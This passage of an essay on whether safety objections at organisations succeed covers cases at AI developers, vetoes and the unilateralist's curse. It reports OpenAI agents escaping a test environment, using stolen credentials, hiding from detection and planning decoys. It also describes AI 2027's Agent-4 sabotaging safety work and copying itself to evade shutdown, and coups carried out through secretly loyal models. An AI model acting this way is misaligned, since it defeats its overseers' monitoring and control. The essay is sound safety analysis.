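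Let *f* be the share of companies committing fraud, *d* the probability that a fraud is caught in normal times, and *D* the probability under this extra scrutiny. The share caught is *f* × *d* among ordinary companies and *f* × *D* among Andersen's former clients. Dividing the first share by the second cancels the unknown *f* and leaves *d*/*D*. Since *D* cannot be more than 1, *d* cannot be more than this ratio.

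The ratio was about one third, so in normal times at least two of every three frauds stay hidden. Dyck and his colleagues estimated that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in any given year, with a range of 7 to 14%. Their method assumes that fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies. If Andersen had attracted dishonest clients, the extra frauds would be due to that rather than to closer scrutiny. The economists found no sign in evidence from before Andersen's collapse that its clients had been worse.

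A similar method could work for safety objections if something exposed the files of many organisations for reasons unrelated to any accident of their own. Suppose a company that certifies chemical plants lost its licence, and new inspectors had to read years of internal correspondence at every plant it had certified. If they found a serious written objection at 30% of those plants, while outsiders knew of one at only 6% of comparable plants, at most a fifth of such objections would normally become known.

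The inspectors could also record what happened to each objection. Counting the objections that managers accepted and those they overruled would give an estimate of *c* for written objections, including cases where nothing went wrong. Comparing each group with what outsiders already knew would give the two retelling rates, *r₁* and *r₂*. Apparently nobody has measured their ratio.

Objections are harder to find than fraud, though. A new auditor can check the numbers in a false account, but a worry mentioned in a corridor leaves no record, and the most successful objections may be the least documented. The method would also miss silent doubters, so it could not estimate *b*. Brian Russell's doubts when the Challenger call resumed are known because he later talked about them, and no search of Thiokol's files would have shown that he had wanted to speak.

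## What has happened to objections at AI developers

Nobody has searched AI companies' files as thoroughly as new auditors searched the books of Arthur Andersen's former clients. Outsiders hear about dissent at AI companies one case at a time, usually because an employee talked, a system misbehaved or a company made an announcement. Most of the cases are also too recent to fit the grid well, because we may know who objected and how managers answered but often don't know whether the danger was real.

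### Objections before a release

In March 2023, two Google employees who reviewed the company's AI products tried to stop the release of Bard, its chatbot rival to ChatGPT, because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to The New York Times, Jen Gennai, who ran the review group, removed their recommendation from the risk assessment and played down the dangers. Gennai replied that reviewers did not decide whether to release Bard because it was an experiment, and that she had corrected errors in the assessment and added some risks to it. Google released Bard that month.

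No known disaster followed, which is only weak evidence that the reviewers were wrong. In a message that Bloomberg published, one employee complained that Bard's scuba diving advice could lead to serious injury or death. If a few people came to harm by following such advice, probably nobody traced it to a chatbot, because harm spread thinly over millions of users is hard to find even years later.

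Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024) reports that OpenAI's leaders launched the model GPT-4o in May 2024 despite employees' concerns about the timetable, and hurried through the safety tests. A spokesperson said the company had cut no corners, though the launch was "stressful for our teams".

A safety board can't use its power to refuse if a company goes ahead without asking, as happened in an earlier case. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, wrote to OpenAI that in 2022 Microsoft had tested GPT-4, then unreleased, in its search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft denied this until a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

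OpenAI has described how it overruled a much vaguer doubt. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's account, published a week later, the automated tests had looked good and a trial group of users had seemed to like the update, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no test for flattery, so it relied on the figures it had. It began withdrawing the update within four days and called the launch the wrong decision.

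Like Boisjoly, the testers could not quantify what worried them, while the people in charge had numbers that supported launching. But the testers only reported an impression, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that any of them asked to stop the launch. The mistake was also easy to reverse, unlike a shuttle launch, although some people may have acted on the model's encouragement in the meantime. OpenAI promised to block future launches over such impressions, even if the measurements looked good.

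### The emails before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes how the agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task. A letter to OpenAI from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) adds that the agents had set up their own message board, tried to avoid detection and planned to use some of their number as decoys.

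Months before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives with their worry that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report based on those messages. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company took no extra precautions. The employees were overruled dissenters because the executives answered their warnings, although the Times and Marcus say that the executives ignored them.

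This case is the closest to Challenger at any AI company. The executives put the schedule first, and the kind of harm the objectors feared followed. The harm was far less serious than in Challenger, since the agents broke into computer systems and there are no reports of anyone being hurt.

Better monitoring might have prevented the break-in. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that OpenAI replayed the incident through its new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. That supports the two employees, though the monitors may have done well partly because their designers already knew what had gone wrong. Someone would also have had to act on the alarm. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws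 and escaping from their test environments.

The Times published the emails after the agents had made them newsworthy, and other warnings at OpenAI may not have been followed by any harm. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff raised concerns about security practices before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Such people can be right for years before anything goes badly wrong, as Ray and Miller were at Marshall. An executive who had received dozens of similar emails might not have singled out these two, but closer monitoring would have cost much less than cancelling a model.

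Six weeks after disclosing the hack, OpenAI overrode another kind of safety concern by releasing GPT-6 Astra. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this text, called the chain of thought, to check what a model is doing. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports experts' worries about "recurrent depth", a design in which a model repeats some internal calculations before writing anything, so that more of its reasoning may never appear as text. OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the company was committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable.

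OpenAI disclosed that Astra was "less monitorable", according to the Office of Senator Blumenthal. Researchers who had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack warned that the new design could make future investigations of this kind harder. Nobody knows yet whether they were right, so the case remains unclassified. It may stay unclassified for a long time, because if they were right, evidence of harm would be harder to find.

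### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and explained why on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Associated Press, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

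Coxon had done research at the two companies for three years, but only the last four months at Anthropic, and he gave up his equity when he left, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Several current employees publicly agreed with him, including Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI behave as its developers intend. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

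Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill requiring a "kill switch" that would let a person turn an AI system off, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill.

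But Solender found that House Republican leaders showed little sign of urgency and had scheduled only four more session days before the November elections. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the speaker of the New York City Council invited Coxon to testify in October, as the council considered its own AI bills.

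Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, partly agreed with Coxon. Four days after the resignation, PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quoted him as saying that an extra year or two spent on safety research could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". It is hard to tell how much Coxon influenced him, because the Hugging Face hack and a similar incident at Anthropic had already put the companies under pressure.

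Coxon objected to a race between companies, and neither Associated Press nor Solender describes a particular decision that he asked a manager to stop. The catastrophe he fears has not happened, though he thinks it could come by the end of the decade. His resignation is therefore not a case of an overruled warning followed by disaster. If the catastrophe never comes, that alone would not prove him wrong, just as Artemis II's safe return barely tested Camarda's estimate of the risk.

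The resignation also left Anthropic with one fewer researcher who might refuse to take part in something worse, a loss that is easy to overlook amid the publicity. Hubinger kept his job. A safety researcher who believes the work will go on without him may do more good by staying, although staying can look like the behaviour of the Milgram volunteers who protested and then pressed the next switch. Nobody can yet say which of the two men chose better.

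### Three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an AI-testing non-profit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang was a programme manager.

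OpenAI said that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. It has not disclosed what the information was. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes a spokesperson describing a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. Citing a letter to OpenAI from twenty House Democrats, Constantin writes that the company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, another group involved in the investigation.

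The three gave different accounts of why they lost their jobs. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She wrote that OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. She said that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

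Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers' joint letter says that he had the support of board members and executives, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. They deny sharing confidential information with outsiders or being behind a leak about Astra's design to the news site The Information.

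The public evidence does not settle the dispute. An AI company has legitimate reasons to protect details of how its agents escaped. If employees make their messages disappear, the company cannot check what they disclosed, and they cannot show that they disclosed nothing. But OpenAI could let an independent reviewer examine whatever evidence its investigation found. Until one has done so, the company's general assurance deserves no more trust than the researchers' more detailed denials.

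Whoever is right, this dispute is about conduct. All three had posted in September about safety or a slower pace of development, but no report describes them trying to stop a deployment that OpenAI then carried out with disastrous results. OpenAI says it agrees with the recommendations in their letter, which include keeping advanced models monitorable and placing outside safety auditors inside the company.

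The dismissals could still make objections rarer. Because the company hasn't explained which rule the three broke, their colleagues don't know what to avoid, and a cautious employee may avoid outside evaluators altogether. Wang thinks the message to those who remain is that "you could be next, without being told why". The House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and to say whether it had dismissed anyone else for doing so.

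### Models that companies held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not release to the general public. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations, to let them repair important systems first. Management made this decision, and Anthropic did not describe it as a response to an employee's objection. The company also wrote that its scaling policy, the rules it had set itself for handling dangerous capabilities, had not required the decision, so management could have chosen differently.

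Safeguards depended more on a rule when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company's scaling policy called for stricter safeguards unless it could rule out that a model would substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not rule this out, so it added the safeguards. Like the law Frances Kelsey applied, the rule put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to go ahead, so no employee had to prove that the model was dangerous. But the rule only changed how Anthropic released the model and did not stop the release. Companies can also rewrite their own rules. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its promise never to train a model without a guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate.

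OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of a model in July 2025 to allow more safety tests. The company planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it on their own computers, and could not have taken them back once published. It published them about three weeks later. Again, no particular objector is known.

In the clearest case of an objection that prevailed, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of concerns its own researchers had voiced, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The statement leaves out the researchers' names and whether they demanded a delay or only reported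 test results.

A week earlier OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had gone beyond their instructions and accessed government websites without permission. OpenAI was responding to incidents that had already happened, so the decision probably took less courage from its staff. At the end of October, Constantin reported that House Democrats wanted the pause to continue until OpenAI had independent oversight.

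| Case | Who objected, and to what | Who decided, and what followed | Place in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, 2023 | Google reviewers, to the release | Google's managers released it; no known disaster | Overruled; danger unclassified |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI staff, to the timetable | OpenAI's leaders kept to it; no known disaster | Overruled; danger unclassified |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers, to its manner | OpenAI released it, then withdrew it within days | Overruled; danger real |
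| Tests of new models, 2026 | Two OpenAI employees, to poor monitoring | Executives kept up the pace; agents broke into Hugging Face | Overruled; danger real |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Safety researchers, to a design that is harder to monitor | OpenAI released it; outcome unknown | Unclassified |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Coxon, to the race between companies | He resigned; Congress debated | Unclassified |
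| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, October 2026 | Disputed | OpenAI dismissed them | Unclassified |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | No known objector | A company rule required stricter safeguards | No known objection |
| OpenAI's open model, July 2025 | No known objector | Management delayed it by about three weeks | No known objection |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No known objector | Management restricted access | No known objection |
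| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI researchers, to unauthorized behaviour | Management delayed it | Prevailed; danger unclassified |

OpenAI's managers rejected a warning about monitoring a few months before the Hugging Face hack, and accepted one about GPT-6.1 Astra two months after disclosing the hack. Two cases can't establish a trend, and the second warning may have come with better evidence. But objections may well have become more likely to succeed after the company was publicly embarrassed. In that case *c*, the probability that an objection succeeds, would be lowest before the first serious accident, when people most need objections to work.

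### Where staff can take an objection

An employee can first raise an objection with a manager or through the company's own reporting system. The larger developers have such systems, but outsiders often can't judge them. In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, graded seven developers and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

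OpenAI had reason to be more open than the others. In 2024 former employees revealed that it had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that they risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice. That July, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's severance and confidentiality agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald.

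In June 2024, a group of current and former staff of AI companies published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) describes it as a call to protect researchers who raise concerns, whether inside the company or in public. The signatories wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and they wanted companies to accept that employees could go public if that failed.

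California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, grants part of this. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting violations of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform their officers and directors of reports at least every quarter.

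SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they report to the authorities, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. Coxon, who worked on the early training of models, would probably not qualify. Korbak and Balesni probably would, but METR, Redwood Research and the readers of X are not protected recipients. The law would help them only if they had also reported a danger to a protected recipient and OpenAI had dismissed them for that.

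European law is broader in this respect. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects people who go public if earlier reports led to no suitable action within the time allowed, or if the danger to the public is imminent. An employer that dismisses a whistleblower must prove it had another reason. The European AI Office, which supervises the largest models, has had an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. But the directive protects reports of breaches of EU law, and a dangerous deployment can be legal.

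These laws are mostly meant to raise *b*, the probability that someone who sees a danger objects. They do much less for *c*, because none of them lets an employee stop a release. The quarterly reports to directors may help a little, since the people with the final say on Challenger's launch never heard the objection. The dismissed researchers' proposal to put outside auditors inside OpenAI would add people whose careers depend less on the company, although the company could still overrule them. Beri and Baker's proposed whistleblower office would also receive warnings but could not halt anything by itself.

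A company could go further by copying the NRC's non-concurrence process. Safety staff would endorse or refuse to endorse each release, with written reasons, and an executive who overruled them would have to reply in writing. Researchers would still have no veto, but their objections would be on record before anyone knew how the release turned out. The process would also have made it harder to remove the reviewers' recommendation on Bard without leaving a trace.

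Some people appear to use the existing routes. The two OpenAI employees wrote to executives, the company's researchers spoke up about GPT-6.1 Astra, and the 2024 whistleblowers went to a regulator. Nobody has published the data needed to calculate how often such reports succeed. California's attorney general must start publishing anonymised, aggregated information about employees' reports in 2027. That information could show whether people use the official channel, but most objections that managers accept will never reach the attorney general.

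In September 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office asked OpenAI to list every recommendation from the Safety and Security Committee, which advises OpenAI's board, that the company had rejected or not carried out. With a list of the accepted recommendations as well, outsiders could calculate a success rate for one kind of objection at one company.

### How outsiders come to know

Of the six objections in the table to specific releases or sets of tests, one prevailed. One in six is not a reliable estimate of the success rate at AI companies, because the outcome of an objection affects whether and how it becomes public.

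Leaks mostly reveal conflict. The New York Times had an obvious story once OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies and the newspaper could show that executives had received a warning. If the executives had quietly improved the monitoring, the break-ins might not have happened, and the two employees would have had little reason to show anyone their emails.

Companies choose which acts of restraint to announce. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while politicians were pressing the industry to be more careful. The concerns may have been sincere, but the company also stood to gain from publishing them. Talk of danger can also work as advertising. The Associated Press notes that sceptics think companies warn about their own technology to make it look all-powerful, although Coxon insisted that his posts were not a marketing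 stunt.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that he had written a 52-page memo criticising Altman before the board briefly removed Altman in 2023. Sutskever had sent it in a form that would disappear because he was afraid it would leak. The memo was more about Altman's conduct as a leader than about any one deployment, but without the lawsuit the public might never have learned how detailed the internal objections were.

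Even official investigations cover only part of the record. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research data on only one week of the rogue operation, according to reporting cited by the Office of Senator Blumenthal. Other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts by agents on an abandoned German website, and suggested that OpenAI had known about them by June. An OpenAI employee told Time that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The Office of Representative Casar complained that OpenAI had not released logs requested by members of Congress. Employees' objections must be even harder to count than these incidents.

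At AI companies, the share of successful objections that become known (*r₁*) seems to depend largely on what managers choose to announce. The share of overruled objections that become known (*r₂*) seems to depend on harm, litigation and whether employees are willing to talk. Nobody knows which share is larger. The October dismissals may already be lowering *r₂*, because employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information will probably be slower to show their emails to a reporter.

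## Why one refusal may not be enough for AI

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read scenario of how AI could go wrong, the future depends on a committee vote. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has a new system, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any human. In September 2027 the company's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging the work meant to keep AI under control. They ask managers to shelve it, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind. In October someone leaks their memo to The New York Times, and the government forms an oversight committee with the company's leaders. The researchers present their case again. In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030, while in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down and people stay in control.

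The endings differ by only two votes. Even in the ending where almost everyone dies, people noticed the danger, objected to it and leaked the evidence, and four committee members voted against continuing to use Agent-4. If any of the four had held a veto, as Arkhipov did in the familiar version of the B-59 story, the company would have stopped using it.

Neither the passage on the vote nor the appendix on the two endings gives a probability for either result. Kokotajlo and his co-writers wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to the point where the endings split and wrote the most likely path they could find to a future with humans in control. They think slowing down is the better choice, but they don't recommend the rest of the second ending as a plan.

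Eli Lifland, one of the five writers, said in AXRP's podcast episode *50* (2026) that they considered both outcomes plausible and worried that a single ending would make them look too confident. They also tried to write a happy ending in which a delay of two or three months was not enough to make AI safe, but could not find a realistic one. So in their scenario, a good outcome depends on luck even after the right vote. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, goes further and calls the race ending the only realistic path.

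### One veto or five stops

Suppose that *k* people can each veto a decision, and that each does so with probability *q*, independently of the others. The decision goes ahead only if nobody vetoes it, so the chance of a stop is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. With three people and a 10% chance each, the chance of a stop is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. It rises quickly as more people get a veto.

Suppose that *N* developers are about to release equally dangerous systems, and that one release is enough to cause the disaster, so every developer has to stop. If each does so with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that they all stop is *p*^*N*. For five developers that each have the three-person veto, this is 0.271⁵, or about 0.15%.

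| Chance that each developer stops | Two developers all stop | Three all stop | Five all stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 7% | 2% | 0.15% |
| 50% | 25% | 13% | 3% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |

For an even chance that all five companies stop, each would need to be about 87% likely to stop. If each person with a veto would refuse only 10% of the time, every company would need to give 20 people a veto to reach 87%.

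The second formula is too pessimistic if each release causes only its own share of the harm, because then stopping any release reduces the total. It also assumes that the developers are equally advanced. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind, so stopping OpenBrain would at least cause a delay. The LessWrong version of *Thoughts on AI 2027* disputes that lead, describing the leading companies as "largely within spitting distance of each other".

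A follow-up scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), puts three American companies about a month apart in AI development. The President orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4, but Agent-4, which helps run the company's cybersecurity, has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy. The Chinese developer freezes its copy too, but only after Agent-4 has sent itself to data centres around the world. The scenario is fiction and assumes an AI system cunning enough to plan an escape, but it illustrates why *N* may have to be the number of copies rather than companies.

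### When one decision affects another

Both formulas assume that people decide independently, which they rarely do. With three people who each have a veto, the chance of a stop ranges from 10% if they always decide alike to 30% if their refusals never coincide, so the 27% calculated by assuming independence is close to the best possible result. For the five developers, the chance that all stop ranges from zero to 27%, so the 0.15% calculated the same way is close to the worst.

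Shared influences therefore tend to make a stop less likely inside a company and more likely across an industry. When colleagues have the same boss and the same deadline, and wait for each other to speak, giving more of them a veto adds little. But a law or a frightening accident that affects every developer at once can make it far more likely that they all stop. Suppose there are five developers and a one in five chance of such an event. Each developer is 90% likely to stop if it happens and 11% likely if it doesn't. Each then has about a 27% chance of stopping overall, but the chance that all five stop is about 12%, compared with 0.15% if their decisions were independent.

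Competition, by contrast, could make the chance even lower than 0.15%. If a company that stops loses its customers and investors to the others, each stop makes the next one less likely.

People at the AI companies seem to understand this. After the Hugging Face break-in, staff at several of them signed a letter asking the government to step in. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the labs want rules that bind them all at once, with a way to verify compliance. The *AI 2027* team now recommends something similar between countries, a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the deal would ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI rapidly improves itself, so that superintelligence would arrive only in 2040, after a cautious decade spent making it safe.

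A common rule can also spread a mistake. If one regulator wrongly decides that a system is safe, all five companies may deploy it, including one that would otherwise have refused.

Governments could instead reduce *N*. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the President closes the advanced AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. That leaves fewer decisions to get right, but it also gives a small group enormous power, and some of its members fantasise about taking over the world.

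A single project would need many people who could stop it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes letting both technical staff and leaders trigger an emergency pause. An expert board would have legal authority to block the training of new models, and the team could continue past each checkpoint only after making a positive case that doing so was safe. Staff would have a channel for objections, which would have to be resolved, and a representative would speak for anyone who wanted to stay anonymous. Boisjoly had none of these. The checkpoints may matter most because they make stopping the default, so it wouldn't depend on anyone being brave.

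### The most optimistic developer decides

A harmful action can go ahead even when nobody is reckless. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several agents who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take some action alone, and each estimates its value with a random error. If the action is actually harmful, the agent who overestimates its value most may still think it worthwhile and take it, even if all the others refuse. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

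Let *V* be the true value of the action, and *F* the cumulative distribution of the errors, so that *F*(*x*) is the chance of an error no greater than *x*. A single agent wrongly judges a harmful action to be good with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*). The chance that at least one of *N* agents does so is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, each agent has a 16% chance of misjudging the action. The chance that someone goes ahead is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. This has the same form as the veto formula, but here each extra person makes it more likely that someone acts.

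Good intentions and fairly good judgment may not be enough for AI developers. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents share their evidence, hold a majority vote, or require a wider margin before acting. In one version of their model, the best threshold for going ahead rises from 0.54 with two agents to 1 with four. As a precedent for deciding together, they cite the American microbiologists who suspended recombinant DNA research in 1974 until they agreed on safety guidelines the following year.

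They also point out that if only those able to take the action can vote, the vote excludes anyone who decided long ago that the action was a bad idea and never acquired the means to take it. This problem applies to AI because people who think nobody should build superintelligence seldom run companies that are trying to build it.

Vetoes suffer from the same curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic person decides. If each of the 20 people with a veto in a company objected to harmless releases as often as to dangerous ones, together they would also block 88% of the harmless ones. If each objected to a harmless release only 1% of the time, they would block 18%. How much extra vetoes help therefore depends on how well people can tell dangerous systems from safe ones. A mistaken veto usually does less harm than a mistaken release, since a company can release a model next month but may not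 be able to take it back. But it still does some harm, as when regulators delay useful drugs.

Bostrom and colleagues would advise a lone objector to ask why everyone else wants to go ahead. This helps if the others have made up their own minds. But at Thiokol, most of the engineers who said nothing were also opposed, so anyone who took their silence for agreement would have been wrong.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that lone actors often seem to have done good, and give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply, emphasizes this concession. But Bostrom and colleagues suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. If so, the case for acting alone has the same weakness as the case for expecting someone like Petrov.

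Real people are a little more cautious than the model. In *It Only Takes One* (2024), Lewis, Allen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers, doctors and elected policymakers. People usually went ahead too often, but they disliked being solely responsible for a bad result. When only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, this reluctance reduced the error. Few companies can build the most advanced AI, so the same reluctance may help among them. However, the participants shared a goal, whereas AI companies also compete with each other.

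### A danger without a launch key

A launch order has one decisive moment, but an AI system may have several or none. If a company can withdraw a model, people can object again after a first objection fails. Suppose a dangerous model faces three reviews before it does serious harm, each with an independent 27% chance of stopping it. The chance that at least one stops it is 61%. OpenAI had this kind of second chance with its flattering update to GPT-4o. Once a company has published a model's weights, or a thief has copied them, later reviews can do much less.

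Some of the most dangerous uses of AI may never involve a release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines models that developers use inside their own companies, for example to write training code or do safety research. A misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend) could sabotage that research or corrupt the training data of its successors. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries, and the EU's code of practice calls for information about how developers use their models, but neither specifies exactly what they must disclose. Outsiders can't object to a system they have never heard of. In *AI 2027*, the public first learns of Agent-4 from the leak, and only about ten experienced alignment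 researchers at OpenBrain know about it.

*Could you have stopped Chernobyl?* takes this argument furthest. It invites readers to imagine themselves in Beirut in 2019, when officials had been writing letters about the ammonium nitrate for years, rather than as a guard outside a reactor's control room. According to the post, an AI catastrophe would probably look the same, with a lot of talk and no critical moment. A commenter added that AI has no global control room where panicky measures could make a difference.

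The comparison is partly right, because companies hand over work to AI a little at a time, and no single step looks like the one to refuse. But AI developers do hold meetings about what to train and release, and OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that such a meeting can end with a decision to stop. A bigger difference is that the danger in Beirut would have stayed in the hangar even if everyone had gone home. New AI systems appear only if people keep building them, so for now thousands of employees can refuse to do that work.

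### Work that no longer needs people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that anyone who wanted to seize a country has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that their power to refuse has been a check on leaders. That check may not last, because a small group could manage without soldiers and officials if AI systems can do their work. The systems might openly obey a head of state or a company's chief executive, or have secret loyalties that someone built into them.

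The argument is about coups, but it also applies to dangerous AI projects. *AI 2027* describes both stages. When the White House wants to replace OpenBrain's chief executive, employee protests make it back down. Yet 300,000 copies of Agent-4 already do most of the research, so a strike by human researchers would soon make little difference. In the veto formula, *k* shrinks as the company needs fewer people.

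Military forces may do the same. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that commanders will come to see human operators as slow and expensive. It suggests that each country might be safer if it insisted that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons.

Developers could train AI systems to refuse, and Davidson and his co-authors want them to refuse to help with coups. But thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same decision for the same reasons, so the chance that at least one would refuse would be close to that of a single copy refusing. If training or a hidden instruction removed the refusal from one copy, it would probably remove it from all.

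### Weeks instead of minutes

In other ways, objectors have a better chance with AI than in a submarine or a missile bunker. Petrov had minutes, and the Thiokol engineers had an evening. AI companies train and test a model for weeks or months before they release it, which gives people time to check their evidence, find allies and appeal above their manager. Even in the fast-moving scenario of *AI 2027*, weeks pass between the memo and the vote. On balance, time probably favours the objectors, who usually start with less evidence and less power, though those who want to go ahead can also use it to commission more reassuring tests or wait for the objectors to tire.

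AI companies also employ whole teams to find out what could go wrong, whereas Soviet officers were trained to pass on alarms. The letter that Fortune reported shows that people at several labs are worried. This should raise *a*, the probability that someone notices the danger, and perhaps *b*, the probability that they object, but it does not give any of these people a veto.

Outsiders can find problems too. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Government testers in Britain and the United States found ways around safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies used the results to strengthen those safeguards. These testers had the companies' permission, and in these cases they helped repair safeguards rather than stop a deployment. Still, a company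 can accept a repair more easily than a refusal, and a repair may remove the danger.

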